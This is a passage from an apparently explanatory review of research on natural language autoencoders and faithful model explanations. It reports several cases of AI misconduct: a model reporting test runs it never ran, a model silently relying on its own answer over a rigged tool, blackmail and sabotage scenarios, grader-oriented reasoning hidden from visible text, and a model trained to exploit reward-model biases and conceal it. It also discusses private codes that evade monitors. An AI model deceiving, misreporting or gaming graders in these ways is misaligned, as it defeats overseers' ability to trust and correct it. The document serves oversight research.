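Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference between the original and edited descriptions produced more odd answers than steering with a random direction, even though the edit gave the model no number to copy. The setup is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's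 public interface.

#### Leads that other methods confirmed

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" still produced a Russian answer. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is probably the best of the case studies, because the training data confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

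In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers interpret these mentions as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

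### Detecting whether a model suspects a test

Developers want to know when a model recognises a safety test without saying so, since it may behave differently outside tests. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In a transcript where it declined to do so and never mentioned a test, one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

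To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model grade their descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

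The any-of-50 rule makes these percentages hard to interpret. A rate of 26% could come from as few as 26 descriptions out of every 5,000. The rule can also miss many cases of awareness. On the blackmail test, awareness showed up less often in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own words, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. The descriptions didn't mention the model's suspicion even right next to the words that expressed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

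They tested it by changing conditions in ways that should make the model more or less suspicious. Adding an internal direction associated with being tested raised the measured rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

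Both results are what one would expect if the NLA reads a real suspicion, but the verbalizer is a full language model and could be adding its own inferences. If an activation encodes only "bug report for the Django software library", the verbalizer may name SWE-bench because it has learned that such reports appear in that benchmark. More realistic prompts would remove that cue as well. Steering puts the idea of a test into the activation, so it shows that the verbalizer can report the idea when it is present, but not that it was present before steering. The researchers suggest that a verbalizer is less prone to such inferences than a model with the whole transcript, because it works from a single activation. That seems reasonable, but they offer it as speculation.

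### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Here the researchers knew the answer in advance because the target was a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden aim. That aim was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training. The training text included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

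An AI agent audited this model and won if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Most audits still failed, but this is good evidence that an NLA can be useful, because the result depends on a fact about the model rather than on how convincing the descriptions sound.

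The auditing result is weaker evidence that each description reflects its activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its parameters already contained knowledge of the invented study. When a description names the study, the name may come from the activation or from those parameters, though it helps an auditor in either case. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA for a later layer described individual biases but never mentioned reward models. When auditors could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and having one didn't help.

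Anthropic has continued to use the method in audits before release. In June 2026, it used an NLA to look for places where Claude Mythos 5's internal state differed from its stated reasoning. In some coding tasks during training, the NLA's descriptions often referred to a grader that the model's visible text never mentioned. Linear probes, which are much simpler detectors, gave matching results. Suppressing the probes' directions inside the model also reduced some habits that graders seemed to reward, such as labelling minor decisions as judgment calls. The version of Mythos 5 used in these tests differed somewhat from the final one.

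The same document warns against treating descriptions as reliable readouts of a model's thoughts. In a conversation about its autonomy and retraining, the model calmly ruled out sabotage, while the descriptions referred to "weighing sabotage". Anthropic notes that such a conversation could prompt those associations even if the model had not adopted them.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a session in which the model reported winning test runs although it had no means of running code. Descriptions of the model's activations indicated that it "never actually ran it in the session". A reader can confirm from the transcript that there were no runs, but not that the model was aware of making them up, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

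### Tests for hidden codes

In some early training runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text that only the reconstructor could use, while FVE went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start for this reason, and none of their later runs degenerated this way. They still think training would probably produce hidden codes eventually if it optimised the reward hard enough.

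To look for less obvious codes, they altered finished descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. If the reconstructor relied on particular words or on the order of the points, changing these should greatly reduce its accuracy. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French all preserve the meaning, and all caused only small drops in FVE. The drops did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code in the choice of synonyms or the order of the points.

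It provides little evidence about a code made of false statements. A French translation or paraphrase of the line about the white jacket still mentions a white jacket, so if the reconstructor had learned to associate jackets with comic verse, it could probably still make that association.

Two other alterations did reduce FVE substantially. One made the description coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. These drops may have grown late in training. The researchers don't count them as clear evidence of a code, because both alterations remove information. That reasoning is convincing for the condensed version, but the coherent rewrite is more ambiguous. When two claims contradict each other, at least one is usually false, and a private code consists of false claims that help reconstruction. The rewrite may also have removed true claims,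 so it is unclear whether losing true or false claims lowered FVE.

Outside researchers have since tested for codes more directly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that codes developed consistently in a small artificial setting where the true facts were known exactly.

The developers also considered a simpler shortcut, in which the verbalizer copies the original text for the reconstructor to process again. Descriptions do sometimes quote the text, but they can't reproduce all of it because the activations come from texts longer than the 500-token limit.

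### False claims

Some claims in a description are about the text itself and can be checked against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 extract such claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and judge each one. A substantial share were false. During training, FVE rose and the writing steadily got worse, but the share of false claims stayed roughly flat.

Claims about the general theme of a text were more often right than claims about specific details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage on Korean history, the NLA generated a claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the period that the text did not name. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and relied little on any single detail.

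They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which is encouraging because it means the reconstructor relies more on the true ones. But deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. This makes sense if naming a Korean chronicle that the text never mentions still helps the reconstructor produce an activation about Korean history. The reward would then do little to train the verbalizer to drop the name. These results are averages, and individual transcripts varied so much that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any particular claim.

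The researchers think the flat rate of false claims makes it less likely that the reward itself encourages them. It also means that a large improvement in reconstruction did not noticeably reduce false claims. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones do, further training should replace false claims with true ones, but the researchers say they did not observe this.

These figures all cover claims about the text. An NLA is valuable for its claims about the target's internal state, such as "the model suspects a test". Nobody can check those against a transcript, and their error rate could be higher or lower. A verbalizer may also be unable to express some information. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to put the trigger into words even when simpler tools can detect it.

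Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, which limits how far repeated readings can help. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An NLA does have one advantage over an *activation oracle*, a model that answers questions about an activation, because it doesn't need a question that might suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether the target represents its user as Russian could answer "yes" because of the question's wording, whereas the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian without any such cue.

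## Independent audits of activation descriptions

A false claim in an NLA's description may not affect the description's score. For example, the description of the carrot couplet includes an invented white jacket. If the reconstructor would rebuild the same activation without the jacket, the jacket is an *ignored detail*, which misleads a reader but doesn't help the score. If the reconstructor relies on the jacket, it is a private code. Even then, the jacket may contribute little to the score, because the true statement "this is comic verse" could be enough to rebuild most of the activation. Such a statement gives the *gist*, which is often too vague to help an auditor.

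Anthropic released its training code and several finished NLAs for open models, so outside researchers have been able to investigate what produces a high FVE.

### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to imitate descriptions that Claude wrote. In July 2026, two researchers tampered with those descriptions and measured how much of the tampering survived the main training. They used Anthropic's code with Qwen2.5-7B as the target and capped descriptions at 150 tokens.

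In the simplest test, every warm-start description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line adapted from the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but stopped within the first 100 of about 780 training iterations. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 iterations, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200, 0.6% did.

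Training removed the sentence about Carthage because it was useless, not because it was false. It appeared in every description, so it gave no information about any particular activation and took up tokens that could have carried some. This reason for removal doesn't apply to false text that varies with the activation.

To test that, the researchers asked Claude for statements that were related to each passage but entirely false. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art. Claude wrote that the craft originated in 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and made up a list of materials. It correctly quoted the passage's last word, "wheat", and got the ending right for almost every passage.

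| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after the main training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Here a claim counts as "plausible" if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text, and partly true claims got partial credit. It judged descriptions of 1,000 passages not used in training. The NLA with the false start finished only 0.02 behind the normal run on FVE, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal run is also worrying, because its share of plausible claims fell by nearly two-thirds while its FVE rose.

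One possible explanation is that the reconstruction depends almost entirely on a few true statements. The last paragraph of a description usually covers the final token, which even the false descriptions quoted correctly. Earlier work found that deleting this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two hardly affects it. When the researchers trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67. If so, most of the false claims are details with little or no effect on the reconstruction.

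Their other explanation is that the false statements follow a pattern. What Claude invents depends on the passage, so a reconstructor could learn which inventions go with which kinds of text. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's favourite numbers also picks up its favourite animals. If so, the false statements would be a private code. The run with last paragraphs favours the first explanation, but both could be partly right. The experiment also used one small model and a fifth of the original training documents.

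### Changing one claim at a time

A more direct way to find out whether the reconstructor uses a claim is to change that claim and nothing else. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto did this with Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The audit scores a reconstruction $\hat h$ by its cosine similarity to the true activation $h$, rescaled so that an unrelated activation gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1:

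$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

A language model then replaces one specific claim with an alternative, such as another name or date, and the reconstructor runs on the edited description. If the score falls by more than a set threshold, the reconstruction depends on the claim.

The original descriptions scored 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% mattered at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

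These figures depend on careful editing. One editing model that Dingeto tried made a clean change only 68% of the time. Most of its other edits also rewrote neighbouring text, which made claims look about seven times as important as they were. The model used for the published figures made a clean change 99.3% of the time.

The 2% is a lower bound because the test often misses information that the reconstructor uses. In a check on topics known to be in the activations, reconstruction scores recovered only 28%. Descriptions also tend to repeat information, so changing one mention of a rabbit may have little effect if three others remain. The true share could be several times higher, though that would still be small.

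Other edits suggest that the score comes mostly from the description's gist. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89% of its score, while masking its content words left only 4%. Reconstruction therefore depends on the content words as a group, but hardly on any single claim. A code spread across many words could produce the same pattern. But after correcting for chance, linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations with only about 6% accuracy, compared with 18% for the general topic. The verbalizer probably invents many details because the activation doesn't contain them, or doesn't contain them in a form that a linear probe can recover.

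Kevin Denamganaï's experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* supports the same conclusion. He used an NLA's own reconstructor to choose between competing descriptions of an activation. The reconstructor chose the right description over one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the other description differed only by a single false claim, the reconstructor chose correctly 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so its accuracy may have been no better than chance.

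That second test has only 35 comparisons, and it treats the verbalizer's own description as the true one. If the original claim was also false, there was no correct answer for the reconstructor to find. Denamganaï also had an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions. This reduced accuracy only slightly, and Denamganaï concludes that this NLA has no private code. But like the developers' paraphrase test, the rewriting test can't rule out a code made of false statements.

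### Private codes in artificial stories

To test for such codes, Dingeto generated short stories from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, so the content of each story was known exactly. The target was a small language model trained on 120,000 of these stories. Dingeto took activations from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so the activations could not contain the last two.

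One story was about Mia, a forest and a compass, and later juggling and a bead. The NLA described Mia at the market with a mirror, then painting and finding a shell. This description scored 0.94.

| Word in the description | True? | Fall in score when changed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 | True, but the reconstructor hardly uses it |
| market | No | 0.10 | Code |
| mirror | No | 0.11 | Code |
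| paint | No | 0.14 | Code |
| shell | No | 0.00 | Ignored detail |

The reconstructor relied more on three false words than on the one true word. Codes like these appeared in all five standard runs. Three runs used this template, and two used a second one about a marketplace. In the slots with codes, the share of words the reconstructor relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of words that were true.

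A fall in score alone doesn't prove that the two networks share a private convention. The score could also fall because "market" describes this activation better than the alternatives, in a way any reader could use. Dingeto therefore replaced the reconstructor with an independent evaluator, another reconstructor trained on activations paired with true descriptions and never on this verbalizer's descriptions. If the convention is private, replacing "market" with another wrong place should barely change this evaluator's score, but replacing a true "forest" with a wrong place should still lower it.

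The results matched this prediction. In the slots with codes, the original reconstructors relied on 53% to 89% of the words, while the independent evaluators relied on only 8% to 23%. Reliance on true claims persisted when the independent evaluators replaced the original reconstructors. If the evaluators were simply less capable, reliance would have fallen for true and false claims alike. Another evaluator, trained on differently worded descriptions, gave nearly the same results.

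This is the clearest evidence that ordinary NLA training can produce a private code, but the setting makes one easy to form. The template requires the verbalizer to name an activity and an ending that the activation can't contain, so those words can encode other information. The small fixed vocabulary also makes a code easier to learn. A verbalizer that writes free text doesn't have to fill these slots, but it has far more words that it could use for a code. The swap results come only from the artificial stories, so they don't show whether the released NLA uses private codes too.

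### Changing the explained model instead

As a remedy, Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the released NLA's verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up both times, but the separate audit of single claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted. Generating five descriptions and keeping the most truthful one reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

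Another attempt trained the target model to make its activations resemble their own reconstructions. This removed from the activations whatever information the reconstructions lacked. Even newly trained probes could no longer recover that information, although the target model predicted text as well as before.

The fix that worked in the artificial stories also trains the target, but towards facts from outside it. RECAP (for "readable encodings via co-trained auxiliary predictors") adds small linear predictors that must read chosen facts, such as the place in a story, directly from the activation. Training minimises

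$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+w\,\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}(\theta,\phi)$$

where $\theta$ is the target's parameters and $\phi$ the predictors' parameters. The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ is its weight. No text passes between the target and the predictors, so they can't develop a code in words.

After RECAP training, new probes could read the chosen facts perfectly, and the target's text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. NLAs trained from scratch on these targets stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, under both kinds of evaluator, and no codes appeared in five runs. The NLAs still invented activities and endings where the activation lacked that information, but the reconstructor did not use these details.

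The result was only partial on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. With RECAP, 44% of the words a new NLA named were correct, compared with 6% without it. False words that the reconstructor relied on became less common but didn't disappear. A simple probe is the better tool for auditing the chosen content, because it read that content more accurately than the verbalizer stated it. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, up from 82%.

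The penalty was about 0.01 nats for 64 words, too small to distinguish from zero, and between 0.14 and 0.20 nats for 512 words. Most of the benefit vanished within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, so a developer would have to keep them running.

A larger limitation is that someone has to choose the facts in advance and label them correctly. RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the chosen list. Developers value NLAs because they can describe things nobody thought to ask about, but there are no labels to train on for a claim such as "the model suspects a test". RECAP also ensures only that the activation contains a fact, not that the target model uses it. When Dingeto altered the chosen content inside the target model, the model's behaviour barely changed.

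### More useful and less accurate

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured how descriptions of ordinary text change during training. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as judge in three separate roles:

- To measure usefulness, the judge reads only the description and answers questions about the source text, its continuation or the target's response.
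- To measure *confabulation*, it reads the source text too and counts claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support.
- To measure writing quality, it reads only the description and marks unclear, contradictory or repetitive passages.

The main measure of usefulness uses pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge answers "Who lent the book?" once from the right description and once from the description of the other text. The score is

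$$\log\frac{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{right description})}{p(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{other description})}$$

A description that says only that someone lent a book scores zero, so giving the gist is not enough.

This score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 nats after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. Most of the rise came from the other text's description becoming more misleading. This is partly because, with two possible answers, a description can help by at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the harm from a misleading one has no limit. The right description's contribution also grew, from at most 0.29 nats to as much as 0.49. A private code couldn't have caused this, because the judge took no part in the training.

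Confabulation and writing defects grew over the same period. Lek and colleagues combined the two into an index that correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, so the finished NLAs are better evidence. In the four that Anthropic released, the judge found that 76% to 93% of claims lacked support in the text. Yet when the same NLAs described a separate set of texts, the judge picked the true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time.

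One example shows that a description can be both useful and wrong. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but the description still conveys that the text is about to give someone's real name. The reconstructor may ignore the wrong names, or they may help it by indicating that a surname comes next. The study didn't change individual claims, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

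#### What squared error leaves out

The training reward has no term for truth, so a false name that moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original raises it.

Lek and colleagues point out that squared error also fails to reward some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the description correctly says "horizontal". That rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor still has to produce a single arrow. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 when it is correct and 4 when the answer is "left", which averages 2. Without the description, the best average is also 2. In general, for activations of length 1, the lowest expected error given a description $z$ is

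$$2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Right and left average to zero, and so do all four directions, so the true statement earns nothing.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The reconstructor has to work out what noise was added. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now settles the matter. The verbalizer's reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

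$$R(h,z)=-\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb E_{\epsilon}\,\big\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\big\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, and $\lambda$ is the log of the signal-to-noise ratio. In the four-direction example, the description "horizontal" raises the expected reward by about 0.69 nats, as it should, because it rules out half the possibilities.

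| Target | Method | Properties of the text identified | Target's response predicted (F1) | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% |

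Flow-NLA was about as useful as the standard method and confabulated less on all three models, but most of its claims were still unsupported. It mainly kept confabulation near the level of the warm start. The theory doesn't fully explain this result, because it shows that squared error can be insensitive to true information but not that the new reward disfavours false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also scores descriptions with a slowly updated average of the reconstructor, so the reward isn't the only difference between the methods.

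#### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded accuracy more directly on Qwen3-8B. For the last 50 iterations of training, a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The verbalizer could avoid false claims by saying little that anyone could check.

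Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful for auditing. Scores on all their tests rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. After that, descriptions became worse at revealing which technique the target had used on a maths problem, or when a book was written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that details with more effect on the activation replace those with little effect.

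### Why the developers saw no increase

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat share of false claims during training, but the later studies found an increase.

| Targets | Token limit | Judge | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | About 500 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | False claims roughly flat |
| Qwen2.5-7B (the control in the Carthage tests) | 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Implausible claims up from 79% to 92% |
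| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B | 150 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Confabulation up by as much as 11 points |

The studies examined different models, so their findings don't contradict each other. The open models are small, and an activation from a small model may contain fewer details for a verbalizer to get right. The tighter token limit could also matter, since it leaves less room for true statements that help the reconstruction only slightly. None of the studies varied these factors separately.

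Lek and colleagues also define confabulation more broadly. They count any claim that the text doesn't support, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for claims that were verifiably false. If training makes descriptions more specific, unsupported details can become more common even if few are provably false. The Carthage researchers skipped claims that the judge couldn't settle and still found a steep increase, so the difference in definition is unlikely to fully explain the different results.

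Running one judge on all of these NLAs would help settle the question, but outsiders can't, because Anthropic has released NLAs only for open models. For now, the flat rate on Claude models is not a good reason to expect the reward to be harmless in general. An increase in false claims doesn't by itself indicate a private code either, since ignored details can increase too.

### Whether identifying an activation explains it

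These audits check claims about the text. Auditors care more about claims about what an activation does, such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader". Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction can't support such claims, however accurate it is.

A description might say that a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state, and may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. The claim about softening bad news explains what the state is for. If someone deleted that claim, or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the new claim was true.

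In one experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap would not have had this effect. An intervention can therefore prove an explanation wrong in a way that a reconstruction score can't.

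The argument is convincing as a criticism of the score. It also fits the audits, in which descriptions made it easy to identify the right activation but did little to help distinguish true claims from false ones. Bazzani and Mossing ran a test closer to the kind of claim at issue. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and asked a judge to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. They could check the judge's decision by removing the mark and asking Qwen3-8B again. Scores on this test improved early in training but then stopped improving, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

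Šekrst and Geld go too far when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to claims about what a state does. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of an Opus 4.6 activation altered the reconstructed activation enough that steering with it changed the model's choice of number. They reply that the edit only selected a different activation, and that the steering, not the score, showed what that activation did. They are right that the evidence came from the steering. But if words about a state's role can select the right activation, the reconstructor has learned something about which roles go with which activations, so the score is at least somewhat sensitive to those words.

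NLAs can still be useful despite this argument. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could usually judge a writer's native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from several NLA descriptions than from the text itself. Such facts only identify what the activation contains, but an auditor may want to know them.

Šekrst and Geld propose listing claims about a state's role separately and marking them as hypotheses until they pass an independent test. They also propose using the known rate of false claims about the text as a minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check. The second proposal lacks support because the error rate for uncheckable claims could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the text.

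Their suggested test starts with editing the claim and running the description through the reconstructor again. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does change, a researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The test takes little enough compute to automate, but few claims may reach the steering step. In Dingeto's audit, about 98% of specific claims about the text had no detectable effect on the reconstruction, and nobody has yet measured this for claims about what the model is doing.

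## Rewarding language models for explaining their own answers

A claim about why a model gave an answer is easier to test than a claim about one of its activations, because anyone can change the question and run the model again. Language models explain their answers in plain text whenever a user asks for a reason. Several groups have tried to train models to give accurate explanations, which again requires a way to score them.

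### Restating the answer

A model's explanations make it *simulatable* if someone who reads them can predict its outputs better than someone who doesn't. This is close to predictive sufficiency, except that the reader, called the simulator, also has the question. Suppose a model picks option B and explains, "I chose B because it is B." Any simulator will predict B, so the explanation gets the top score without giving a reason.

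In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed a score that corrects for this. They used multiple-choice commonsense questions and pairs of sentences where the task is to decide whether one follows from the other. Their simulator, a small language model, learned to predict another model's answers from the question and the explanation. During training they sometimes withheld one of the two so that the simulator could also predict answers from either alone.

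If the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as *leaking* ($k_i=1$). The score then compares predictions with and without the explanation, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations:

$$d_i=\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,\hat e_i]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i],\qquad \text{LAS}=\frac12\Big(\frac1{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}d_i+\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}d_i\Big)$$

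Here $x_i$ is the question, $\hat e_i$ the explanation and $\hat y_i$ the model's answer. Each $\mathbb 1$ equals 1 if the simulator predicts that answer correctly and 0 if it doesn't. There are $n_1$ leaking explanations and $n_0$ others.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 explanations restate the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy from 60% to 100%. The other ten are misleading and lower it from 60% to 40%. The average gain across all 100 is 34 points, but the adjusted score is (40 − 20)/2, or 10 points.

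The score includes explanations that leak the answer, because good explanations often do. By the simulator's estimate, human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence pairs. The table shows results for the common-sense questions.

| Who wrote the explanations | Simulator accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
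| A model that answers, then explains | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A model that explains every option, then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |

A developer who went by simulator accuracy would choose the model in the second row, whose explanations had no clear benefit after the adjustment. Human ratings wouldn't prevent this mistake. When Hase and colleagues asked paid workers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

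The adjustment has two weaknesses. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score. The simulator also trains on the explanations it scores, so it isn't an independent evaluator and could learn a convention in their wording. For example, explanations might begin with "Well" whenever the answer was not the one the question suggested. That word alone wouldn't reveal the answer, so the explanation wouldn't count as leaking, but a simulator that also saw the question could use the word to predict the answer.

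Hase and colleagues also trained explainers jointly with a simulator. They rewarded explanations that helped the simulator when it had the question, and penalised explanations that were sufficient by themselves. With $p$ as the simulator's probability and $\alpha$ as a weight, the reward was

$$\alpha\log p(\hat y\mid x,\hat e)-(1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y\mid\hat e)$$

For the model in the second row, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, and the adjusted score rose from −1.3 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. Only one of four such comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, from −15.8 to −10.1 on the sentence pairs. Even then, the explanations did more harm than good by this measure. A version with reinforcement learning was unstable. The researchers also warn that joint training may lead the two models to use words in unusual ways, which could start a private code.

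### Omissions without a reward

An explanation can omit the deciding factor even if nobody has trained the model to explain well. Puli and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They wrote short reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. This sentence was a "switch feature" because it determined which adjective described the movie.

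They asked Llama 3 to predict the verdict on the film and to select every word it had relied on. It selected only "hollow" when the adjectives stood as written, and only "resplendent" when the second sentence reversed them. The second sentence had evidently affected the selection, but Llama 3 selected no words from it. The same thing happened on more than 70% of the reviews, and STRIPE-X scored the explanations at −2.78, far below the dividing line of −0.69.

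This test involved no reward for predictive explanations, so an omission alone does not show that training on a score has taught a model to encode. Llama 3 may have followed the way people highlight reviews, since most people would probably mark the adjective too.

Newer models also leave out what decided their answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They chose the questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time. When they asked the model whether its answer would change without the hint, it said yes only 8.6% of the time.

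In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) found a similar gap in the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On a set of sentence pairs, a simulator given this reasoning detected only 12% of the cases where a suggestion in the prompt had changed the model's answer.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an explanation of one answer helps a simulator predict the model's answers to other questions. Restating the original answer doesn't help with this. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers "no", the explanation was misleading, even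 though the answer about dolphins was right.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures what the explanation contributes by running the test twice. The simulator first gets the original question, the model's answer and the new question, then gets all three again with the explanation. Since it has the answer both times, an explanation that only restates the answer, such as "I chose B because it is B", gives it no new information.

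#### Admitting the influence of a hint

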